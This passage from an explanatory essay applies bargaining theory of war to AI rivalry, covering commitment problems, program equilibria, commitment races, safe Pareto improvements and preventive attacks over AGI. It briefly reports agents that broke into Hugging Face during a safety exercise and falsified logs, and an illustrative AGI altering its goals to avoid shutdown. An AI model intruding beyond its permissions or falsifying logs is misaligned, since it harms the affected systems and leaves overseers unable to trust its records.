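None of this is enough to produce a war, since two equally uncertain sides might both put the odds at even and settle. Goldstein acknowledges this objection and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they analyse it differently. Bluffs may work better than usual when everybody is so uncertain. And many people may treat human victory as certain because they struggle to see AI as anything but a tool. If war would leave the AI worse off by 0.10 of the value in dispute and humanity by 0.15, people who gave the AI no chance of winning would concede at most 0.15. A deal would then be possible only if the AI put its own chance of winning at 25 percent or less.

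Two states armed with AI would face the same problems with benchmarks, new weapons and opaque systems. They would at least have long experience of judging each other's armed forces, although some of it would lose its value. Autonomous AI systems facing each other would be more alike than people and machines are. If developers had trained them on similar data in similar ways, they might interpret the evidence similarly, which would make mutual optimism less likely. But one of them could still gamble on the other's weakness, even if they agreed about the odds.

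Goldstein recommends that humanity invest in monitoring what AI systems can do and design them to analyse information in ways similar to ours. The second idea is more unusual. Agreeing about the odds of victory matters more for finding a deal than being right about them, because two sides that share a mistaken estimate will still see a range of settlements they both prefer to war.

### Would a faster race leave less room for error?

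If ignorance is the danger, getting through the period of ignorance quickly might be safer. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means a system that can do most valuable intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that the long period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because every government suspects that something powerful is coming but none can tell how close its rivals are. Progress in AI is harder to track than missile numbers because it is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, deeply uncertain about each other, went through repeated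 crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open race would shorten the period of uncertainty. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Even if rivals' forecasts only partly agreed, they might help governments avoid misreading each other.

Kreps's argument assumes moderate transparency. Governments and leading companies would need to be able to follow one another's progress through published evaluations, the amount of computing in use and similar signs, even if they kept their designs secret. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may put itself at a disadvantage, and suggests small steps that each side can verify.

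Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, thinks the speed of the competition is itself a danger. He argues that companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety, and that governments will feel the same pressure as they adopt AI for national security. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that they do serious damage before any human understands what is happening. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and build channels of communication, but he thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

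He is also less confident about what outsiders can see. Large computing facilities are expensive and visible, so rivals can roughly estimate each other's computing power. But a state can hide its control of a data centre by putting it in another country, the same chips can serve many purposes, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Brundage proposes visits to research facilities, advance notice of major new models, and independent audits that check whether a developer is following agreed safety rules without exposing its other secrets. These measures would be a limited, human-run form of verifiable disclosure.

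Kreps and Brundage also expect different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and there is little to gain by shortening it further.

Kreps has good reason to worry about uncertainty, but her case for speed depends almost entirely on the transparency she assumes. A fast, secret race would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement, but each side's intelligence about the other would also go out of date sooner. The collection's editors identify much the same key question, whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. Kreps's own account of the incentive to stay closed suggests that it does.

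### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to one modest step against misunderstanding. A White House fact sheet, issued after a summit in Washington on 25 September, announced a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put to Chinese officials shortly before the summit left out the dispute over American controls on chip exports.

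The announcement didn't define an incident or say which agencies would operate the channel. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reported that the talks before the summit had covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the governments would be likely to use the channel if an AI agent broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side.

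A channel of this kind could help one government learn that an intrusion was an accident, but it wouldn't reveal the facts that matter in the bargaining model, such as how strong the other side's AI was or how much a war would hurt that side. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the claim needs evidence, which may be hard to supply. VOA recounts an episode in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. A government relying on such logs might be wrong about its own side's conduct.

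Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is more relevant to the bargaining problem, because rivals that test models in the same way have less room to disagree about what the models can do. But in mid-November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still quoted an investor asking what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

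Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that, as of 21 November, he had not said what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

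## Could AI powers bind themselves to keep a deal?

Suppose two rivals know all they need to about each other and have found a settlement both prefer to war. They still face Fearon's commitment problem, because both may foresee that one of them will later gain by cheating.

Arms limits are an example. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, North and South turned a third of their combined resources into weapons that neither used. Suppose two powers like these agree to stop. Each gets 2 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other side does, a power gains 1 by cheating, so both cheat, and each ends up with 1 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

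### Why states struggle to bind themselves

Two firms in this position could sign a contract, and a court would punish whichever broke it. Rival states have no court above them, so a treaty lasts only while each government prefers it to the alternative. The government that signs may also lose office to people who want something else.

States can sometimes make a promise credible by arranging to suffer if they break it. In their survey *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) repeat Thomas Schelling's example of the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Its commitment to defend Eastern Europe was credible because it could not have retreated without a huge loss of prestige. Prestige is a poorer guarantee of a promise to disarm. Everyone would have noticed a Soviet retreat, but a state can rearm in secret and lose no prestige until somebody finds out.

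States can also create an enforcer above themselves. The 2026 essay *Freeing Thucydides* notes that the American states gave a federal government control of military force, and that the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation. Rival great powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to bind them. Several proposals would use AI to enforce agreements between such powers, as the court does between the firms.

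### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how two players could escape the prisoner's dilemma without a court. Each player writes a program to choose on its behalf, and a shared computer runs both. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that another program can read. Suppose both players hand in this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the agreement. Otherwise break it.*

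The two texts match, so both programs keep the agreement and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, the unchanged program breaks the agreement, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. The players don't need reputations or future dealings with each other, because the threat of punishment is already in the code.

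Tennenholtz proved more generally that such programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the arms example that payoff is 1.

Exact matching is fragile because an irrelevant comment in one copy of the code would make the other copy defect, as Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Two rival laboratories working separately would never produce identical files. Critch instead proposes a program that uses a limited amount of computation to search for a proof that its counterpart will cooperate.

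Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise does whatever its opponent would do against it. It runs the opponent's program to find out, and that program may in turn run a copy of the first. This chain eventually stops when one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. If the probability is 5 percent, two such programs go through about twenty levels on average, and the cooperation at the bottom is then copied back up through every level. A power that submits a program that always cheats gets 3 in 5 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.10 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that simulation has the advantage of treating two programs that act the same in the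 same way, even if their code differs.

Making commitments through shared source code has been harder in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may do better because they can interpret programs that are written differently. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they wrote code that parsed an opponent's program and adapted to it. But according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), such experiments have produced deceptive behaviour as well as cooperation.

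Each side would have to check that the program it has read is the one that will run, and that the program's decision will be carried out. Tennenholtz distinguishes the two, since the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out their choices. In his example, two programmers decide whether to share disk space, and a single machine could both run the programs and carry out their choices. In an arms treaty, a general might tell a factory to carry on after a program had ordered it to stop. The rivals would then need inspectors in the factory, or a factory that only the program can control.

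The method therefore works best for disputes that software can settle by itself, such as who gets a block of computing time. With autonomous AI systems, a short, readable program that controls what a model can do to the outside world may be easier to trust than the model's opaque weights.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

A conditional commitment is a binding promise whose content depends on what the other side has bound itself to do. Shops make one when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) asked how much such promises could achieve if players could use any commitment device they wanted.

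When two players have a finite number of possible actions, there is a single set of commitment devices that lets them reach, in equilibrium, any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. This includes outcomes that depend on a joint lottery. Each player can always decline to commit and play the game as it stands.

The lottery is needed when a prize can't usefully go to both. In one of their games, each side gets 2 if both fight. If only one gives way, it gets nothing and the other gets 10. If both give way, neither gets anything. When the two sides choose independently, the best equal result averages about 3.1 each, because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. A fair lottery over who gives way raises the average to 5 each. The two sides can run the lottery without an umpire. Each submits a secret number between 0 and 1, and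 the device adds the two and drops any whole number. With 0.7 and 0.6 the result is 0.3, and they might have agreed that B gives way if the result is below 0.5. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result.

The theorem has strict conditions:

- Both players know the game and each other's payoffs. (DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure, described in the previous section, extends the idea to players with secrets.)
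- Each player's device can respond to the device the other has chosen, and it really does control what its owner does.
- The devices respond to each other's rules and not to the resulting actions. Otherwise the rules can contradict each other, as they would if two shops each promised to charge $50 less than the other.

Kalai and colleagues say that their devices are mathematical constructs, which may not be natural in real life. They also leave open whether an outside body would have to build the devices or the players could make their own, which matters a great deal for powers with no authority above them. The theorem also doesn't determine which outcome the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. Many of the contracts would suit both, but no sale happens unless both sign the same one. The buyer and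 seller can discuss which one to sign, but rivals who each want the contract most favourable to themselves may negotiate for a long time.

### A successor built by both sides

Autonomous AI systems might be able to go further and replace themselves. Clifton and colleagues describe a "value handshake", in which two systems jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. The two would agree on the terms, design and train the successor, and then give it control of whatever they had been disputing. Neither would have to trust the other's future intentions, because neither would still be in charge.

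A single system could do something similar by rewriting its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI might do this to earn others' trust. It would have to care how others treat it, expect the change to serve its old goals better, and have goals that outsiders can at least partly observe. In their illustrative story, a machine that wants only paperclips gives equal weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't turn it off. Later it worries that its earlier self may have planted a hidden mechanism to restore the old goals, and uses considerable computing power to look for one.

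Two rivals that built a successor together would have the same worry about it. Each would need to inspect the training data, the training process and the finished system for sabotage. Each would also need evidence that the other had handed everything over and kept no spare copy or hidden arsenal. If the rivals are states, their governments would have to check all this themselves or trust AI systems to do it.

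Certainty isn't necessary. In the earlier example, where A has a 70 percent chance of winning and war would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15, fighting is worth 0.60 to A and 0.15 to B. Suppose the successor is supposed to give A 0.70 and B 0.30, and each side fears that it secretly works for the other and will give its victim nothing. A should accept as long as it puts the chance of such a betrayal below one in seven, whereas B can tolerate a chance of up to one in two. If the treaty gives A 0.80 instead, both can tolerate one in four. The stronger side has more to lose by handing over its power, so it may need a larger share, as well as better inspection, before it agrees. (This is an illustration and comes from no published study.)

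### AI advisers that make and police the treaty

*Freeing Thucydides* applies similar ideas to states whose leaders are still human. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens an established one. The essay, which is explicitly speculative, proposes an AI enforcer that could receive secret information from each side, detect cheating and punish it. Unlike any human institution, an AI that controls weapons might come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely.

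It is hard to imagine a president handing weapons to such a system today. The essay predicts that this will change as armies and economies become automated. By then, leaders would already rely on AI systems for critical work, and those systems would negotiate the treaty and explain why it was better than the alternative. Leaders might accept a lot of doubt if the alternative were war or falling hopelessly behind within months. They could also begin with small agreements and extend them.

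But a leader's trust in their own adviser doesn't help the other side. If an American system negotiates with a Chinese one, each government has to verify that its own adviser is loyal and competent, and both have to verify that the enforcer is neutral. The essay suggests that the AI systems could train the enforcer jointly, inspect each other's weights or hold the enforcer's weights in joint custody. It acknowledges that every means of verification must itself be verified, but argues that an agreement needs only enough verification to make it better than the alternative. That argument is sound, but it doesn't explain how an official who can't inspect an AI system would know when there was enough.

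The essay also acknowledges that a bargain could fail its own citizens. AI systems that are loyal to leaders rather than to countries might help those leaders take everything for themselves and make the arrangement permanent. A government could also have locked itself out of bargaining beforehand by using the same technology to forbid it. (Whether a permanent joint enforcer would in effect be a singleton is a matter for a later section.)

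The essay also leaves open when its settlements would become feasible. Rapid progress in AI would make promises harder to keep, but it would also raise the stakes, which the essay argues would press leaders to negotiate. Higher stakes could just as well make leaders desperate to avoid losing and push them to attack while they can. The argument therefore holds only if AI improves cooperation before it gives anyone a strong temptation to strike.

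### Why capable agents might still fight

In 2022 Clifton and colleagues tried to list every way in which agents who are rational in the game theorist's sense could end up in a costly conflict. By "costly" they mean that some other outcome would have suited all the agents better. Their taxonomy has six causes:

1. An agent has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and can't or won't disclose it.
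2. The agents can't credibly commit to a peaceful outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma.
3. They can't divide the prize and can't hold a lottery for it.
4. They settle into a pattern that is bad for everyone, although a better one is available.
5. They misjudge what the others will do, and their demands clash.
6. An agent refuses to cooperate because it fears that its counterpart punishes those who do.

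The first four can happen even when each agent knows the others' strategies and responds as well as possible. Clashing demands and the fear of punishment arise only when agents are unsure of each other's strategies. Clifton and colleagues believe the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. Their argument relies on the theorem of Kalai and colleagues that some equilibrium is peaceful if agents have no secrets, can make conditional commitments and can run joint lotteries. A game with no peaceful equilibrium must therefore lack at least one of those conditions. The list has more than three items because agents don't always find an equilibrium, even when one exists.

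AI systems could in principle remove several of these causes by proving what they know and binding themselves to agreements. Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why capable systems might still fight. The previous section described these reasons as obstacles to disclosure, but they also hinder commitment.

Early in AI development, competition may be too intense for AI powers to bind themselves in this way. Suppose A has to divert so much effort into building a trustworthy successor that its chance of winning a war falls from 0.70 to 0.55 until the work is done. In the running example, the least A would accept then falls from 0.60 to 0.45. B could demand more during that time, so A may decide not to start building the successor.

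AI powers may also become able to attack each other before they can make binding commitments, since a destructive cyber attack doesn't require knowing how to design a successor that will keep a treaty. And limits of computation may prevent rivals from ever easily confirming that a very complex system will keep its word.

These reasons all concern agents that can't yet prove things or bind themselves, or can do so only partly. But clashing demands, like the 0.80 and 0.65 in the earlier example, can cause a war even when every commitment is fully credible.

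### When both sides bind themselves to 60 percent

Schelling described the danger with two people who bargain by letter. Each letter binds its writer once signed, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may commit themselves to incompatible prices and lose the sale.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an AI version in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover the clash.

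To see why they might, suppose that the sides are equally strong and that war would cost each of them 0.15 of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.35 to each. If neither binds itself, they split the prize evenly. If only one does, the other prefers the remaining 0.40 to war and gives in. The table shows what A and B get in each case, with A's result first. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

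| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| **A binds itself to 60%** | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B binds itself. On average, binding is worth 0.60 − 0.25q to A and staying flexible is worth 0.50 − 0.10q, so A should bind itself whenever q is below two-thirds. If each side thinks the other is 50% likely to bind itself, both bind themselves and war is certain.

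The two sides may still fight even if their predictions are correct. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each binds itself two times in three, so they fight about 44 percent of the time. Each gets 0.43 on average, compared with the 0.50 each would get by splitting the prize peacefully if neither could bind itself. They bind themselves less often when war is more destructive. If each side would lose 0.30 in a war instead of 0.15, each binds itself one time in three, and they fight about 11 percent of the time.

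Baliga and Sjöström's survey describes a related model, in which neither side is sure that its attempt to commit itself will succeed. If attempts take few enough resources, there is again some chance of war. The two sides can't simply agree to ban such tactics, because the tactics are part of how they bargain. The conflict over the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s is an approximate example. The British and French governments built forts and sent expeditions there to claim it. Neither wanted a war, but their forces clashed and neither government found it possible to back down.

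A commitment race is a contest to be the first to make such a demand. The winner gets 0.60 if its rival sees the commitment in time, so each side has a reason to commit early, before it has thought things through. Better technology can make this worse, because a machine can bind itself faster and more firmly than a government can, and it may have no equivalent of a diplomat who finds a way to back down. Clifton and colleagues add that more credible commitments might embolden agents to make threats and carry them out more often.

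### DiGiovanni's two-phase model

The table treats binding as a single choice that both sides make at once. DiGiovanni, who also wrote the Center's agenda, allows for a longer process in his high-level model of AI bargaining, which has two stages. In the first, the agents decide what to bind themselves to, and when. The second begins once each agent knows exactly which bargaining program the other has committed to. The programs then report their demands and what they will do if the demands clash.

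An agent's program can be conditional. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. An agent can also commit partially, for instance by ruling out any share below half while leaving the rest of its program for later. Or it can use the time to think and develop better ways to make commitments.

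An AI power can even choose not to learn what its rival has committed to. Suppose B wants to use a sophisticated program that it can't yet make credible. A may try to commit first to demanding 60 percent, but this works only if B finds out and gives in. If B can show that it has cut off its means of learning about A's commitments, A has less reason to make the demand. DiGiovanni warns that A might also cut off its means of learning about B's commitments. Each would then bargain without knowing what the other had committed to, as in Schelling's example of the letters.

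The model leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time, and it leaves out the choices of the people who develop the AI systems. Its agents may mispredict each other's commitments, so the 44 percent in the example above would not be a forecast. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent, depending on what each side believed when it committed.

### Fallback bargaining

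Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents attach a fallback to their demands. If the first demands clash, the agents try a second way of bargaining before they fight, and a third if that fails too. In the 60 percent case, each side could bind itself to its demand but add that if the other side has also bound itself and has the same fallback, they will simulate a war and honour the result. Single combat between champions was a rough precedent. With equal odds, each side could expect 0.50 instead of the 0.35 it could expect from a real war.

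*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls this kind of fallback "renegotiation". A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that does this whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. According to the Center's agenda, the version in this paper leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. In the 60 percent case, each agent would get at least 0.40.

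But a less harmful fallback encourages both sides to take bigger risks. Suppose the fallback gives each side exactly 0.40 and wastes the remaining fifth of the prize. If both sides kept binding themselves two times in three, their average result would rise from 0.43 to about 0.46. But binding now carries no penalty, since a side gets the same 0.40 from a clash as from giving way. Both therefore bind themselves every time and get 0.40, which avoids war but is less than the 0.43 they averaged when they risked it.

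Agents may therefore join such a scheme only if the other side's demands don't rise as a result. The agenda considers two tests for this. The first requires an agent to demand the same whether or not its counterpart takes part. The second, stricter test requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. An agent that demands 60 percent from everybody, but would have demanded 50 percent if it had known there would be no fallback, passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers don't yet agree on which test is necessary. Both depend on what an agent would have done in other circumstances, which is much harder to verify than what it does.

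### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements for players who send representatives to play on their behalf. The players can jointly restrict what their representatives may do and change the goals they pursue, without having to predict how they will play. One way to keep demands from rising is to improve the original game's results while preserving all its incentives. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other.

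If both drivers dare, each gets −9. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose this, because swerving always gives them more. But 8 is more than the two drivers' combined total in any other outcome, and the first driver could give some of it to the second.

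So the drivers agree to play a stand-in game with the same two moves, and to turn each result into real actions and payments. If the first driver dares and the second swerves in the stand-in game, the second concedes in reality and receives a payment of 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both swerve, each gets 4 instead of 3. If both dare, a lottery makes them crash five times in twelve, and each gets −2 on average instead of −9.

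Each payoff in the stand-in game is half the original plus 2.5, so the incentives stay in proportion. In both games, a driver should dare only if the chance of the other daring is below one in six. Neither driver can lose by switching to the stand-in game, even if they completely disagree about which of them would have backed down. The lottery has to keep some crashes because both drivers would dare if daring became harmless.

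This method doesn't work in the 60 percent case. When neither side or only one binds itself, the two already share the whole prize, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. Those outcomes therefore have to stay the same, and keeping the incentives in proportion then leaves no room to make the war less destructive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider could help by buying a kind of insurance contract whose value depends on the outcome of the stand-in game. With such a buyer, safe improvements exist in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. This seems feasible for two shops, but two AI powers on the brink of war would struggle to find a buyer with enough money, no stake in the war and confidence that the winner would pay.

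The method also assumes, as *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states explicitly, that people or machines will play two games with the same structure in the same way. That assumption is plausible for a program that looks only at payoffs, but less so for a general who regards conceding as a disgrace. Finding a safe improvement can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the problem is NP-complete under certain assumptions about how the representatives play, so no known method stays fast as the games get larger.

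Another form of the idea is a surrogate goal, in which an AI's designers, or the AI itself, make its successor care about something harmless slightly more than about what really matters to them. A rival then has reason to threaten the harmless thing instead. For example, it might threaten to run simulations of clouds that the successor has been built to dislike. If the rival carries out the threat, nobody suffers much. The rival must be able to verify that the new goal is real, or it will go on threatening the old one. According to the agenda, surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

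Agents could also disagree about which safe improvement to use, which would leave them with a bargaining problem again. The Center expects AI systems to use these methods by default, but not with certainty, because the systems or their developers might accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

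## Do rapid shifts in power make agreements impossible to keep?

A government that expects its rival to be much stronger in a year has reason to doubt that a treaty signed today will hold. The rival may sincerely want peace now and still demand more later, when it can get more. Political scientists call it a preventive war when a government attacks because it expects its rival to grow stronger. Fearon set out the logic in his 1995 article, and the political scientist Robert Powell extended it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

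### A war the rising side can't buy off

Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 1 a year to whoever holds it. Each state values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, a weight that economists call the discount factor. Holding the prize for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. One of the states is in decline. It would win a war today with probability 0.5, the winner would keep the prize for good, and fighting would cost the declining side 1. (These figures, and the others worked out in this section, are invented for illustration and come from no published study.) War now is worth

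0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

to the declining side. Now suppose that its chance of winning will drop to 0.2 next year and stay there. War would then be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and the rising side will concede no more than that. The most the rising side can offer this year is the whole of this year's prize, so peace is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

The declining side therefore attacks.

A better deal would give the declining side 0.45 of the prize every year, worth 4.5 in total. The rising side would keep 5.5, whereas a war would give it less than 5. But next year the rising side could cut the payment to 0.1, and the declining side would accept it because fighting would by then bring it nothing better. Both sides can foresee this, so the promise of 0.45 isn't credible. The binding commitments discussed in the previous section would solve the problem if the two states could make them before the shift.

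If the declining side's chance falls only to 0.45, war next year would be worth 3.5 to it. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than war, and the two can settle. The breaking point is the value of q that solves

1 + 0.9 × (10q − 1) = 4,

which is about 0.433. The declining side can tolerate a loss of nearly seven percentage points in one year, but no more. In general, if its chance of winning is p now and q from next year, its cost of war is c and the discount factor is δ, it attacks when

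p − δq > (1 − δ) + c(1 − δ)².

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in five yearly steps of 0.06. The rising side can now keep the peace every year, but it has to hand over 94 percent of the prize in the first year and 70 percent in the fifth. If the same fall takes four years, in steps of 0.075, the first step is too big and there is a war. Powell similarly argues that, in general, bargaining fails when power shifts so far and so fast that the most one side can concede now doesn't make up for what the other will lose later.

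### Why growth can make the problem worse

When power shifts rapidly, patience makes war more likely, although in other situations it often helps rivals cooperate because they have more future gains to lose. The rising side can compensate its rival only with this year's prize. The more the declining side cares about later years, the less that prize makes up for what it expects to lose in them.

| Weight on next year | Value of the prize for ever | Value of war now | Lowest tolerable chance next year | Largest tolerable fall |
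|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4 | 0.433 | 0.067 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 9 | 0.471 | 0.029 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49 | 0.495 | 0.005 |

Fast economic growth has the same effect. If the prize and the losses from war both grow by 10 percent a year, a discount factor of 0.9 works like one of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. A one-percentage-point drop in the declining side's chance of winning is then enough to cause a war. This is a concern if advanced AI produces explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer later usually put less weight on additional income then, which may offset some of this effect.

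Making war more destructive does surprisingly little to prevent it at first. If fighting does 3 units of damage to the declining side instead of 1, the breaking point moves only from 0.433 to 0.411. The extra damage makes war less attractive now, but it also weakens the declining side's bargaining position later. Once the damage passes 4, war now is worth less to the declining side than this year's prize alone. It then has no reason to attack, however steep its decline, as long as the rising side offers it that prize. Nuclear weapons could plausibly do that much damage.

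### First strikes and dangerous concessions

Fearon identified two other commitment problems that can lead to war. One arises when striking first gives a large advantage. In the running example, war would cost A 0.10 of the prize and B 0.15. If A's chance of winning is 0.85 when it strikes first and 0.55 when B does, A will demand at least 0.75 and B will concede at most 0.70, so no division satisfies both. A deal exists only if the gap between the two chances is no greater than the total cost of war, cA + cB. Here the gap is 0.30 and the total cost is 0.25. With chances of 0.80 and 0.60, the two could still settle on anything between 0.70 and 0.75.

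Both sides would welcome a mutual promise not to strike first, but each would gain by breaking it. A war that starts this way is called preemptive, and it can happen even when the rivals' underlying strength isn't changing. A cyber attack that could disable an opponent's data centres before it could respond would increase the advantage of striking first, and so would any weapon that is powerful but easy to destroy before it is used.

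The other problem arises when a concession strengthens the side that receives it. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Finns refused, partly because they feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

Chips and computing capacity could have the same effect as the islands. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute the earlier prize, which yields 1 a year, and each would lose 1 in a war, so that war is worth 4 to each. One demands computing capacity that is worth only 0.05 a year to the other. If the extra chips would raise the receiver's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.60 next year, the giver's chance would fall to 0.40, and war would then be worth only 3 to it. Even if the giver received all of this year's prize in return, it would end up with 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is less than 4, so it would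 rather fight than hand over the chips. War follows if the state that made the demand would also rather fight than go without them.

The giver could offer something else, but only if it doesn't make the receiver stronger. Money may not qualify, because the receiver can spend it on chips. The giver could still make transfers small enough to keep each year's shift in power below the point where the agreement would break down, although that is how the salami tactics described earlier work.

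Powell argued that these problems, like preventive war, arise from a sudden shift in power. The shift can come from the passage of time, a first strike, or the deal itself.

### Would states attack to stop a rival's AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether the race to AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. The research organisation RAND published a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which reaches the same conclusion.

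Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists the framework's four variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*):

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power;
- how well the available kinds of attack would work;
- what those attacks would cost;
- how far leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable, including excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

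The first three have close equivalents in the model above. The fourth relaxes the model's assumption that the rising side will certainly use its new strength. Suppose the rising side might leave the declining side half the prize every year from next year on, a share worth 5 at that point. Let h be the chance that the rising side presses its advantage instead. If it gives up the whole prize this year, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 4h) to the declining side. This is more than 4 if h is below about 42 percent. A rising power can reduce the danger by persuading its rival that it will probably show restraint, even if it can't prove it.

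According to the passage Clark quotes, the pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first state to reach AGI will keep its lead. The pressure is lower if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind still has time to catch up.

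Burdette and Demelash also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A monopolist has a motive to attack if its rival is about to catch up, because its own power is about to decline. If its chance of winning is 0.8 now and will be 0.5 next year, war is worth 7 to it and peace at most 4.6. For a state that is about to fall behind, with a chance dropping from 0.5 to 0.2, the corresponding values are 4 and 1.9. Both states have a motive, but the monopolist might also be better able to attack, because the AI that gives it the lead could make an attack more effective and reduce its losses.

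### Threats of sabotage

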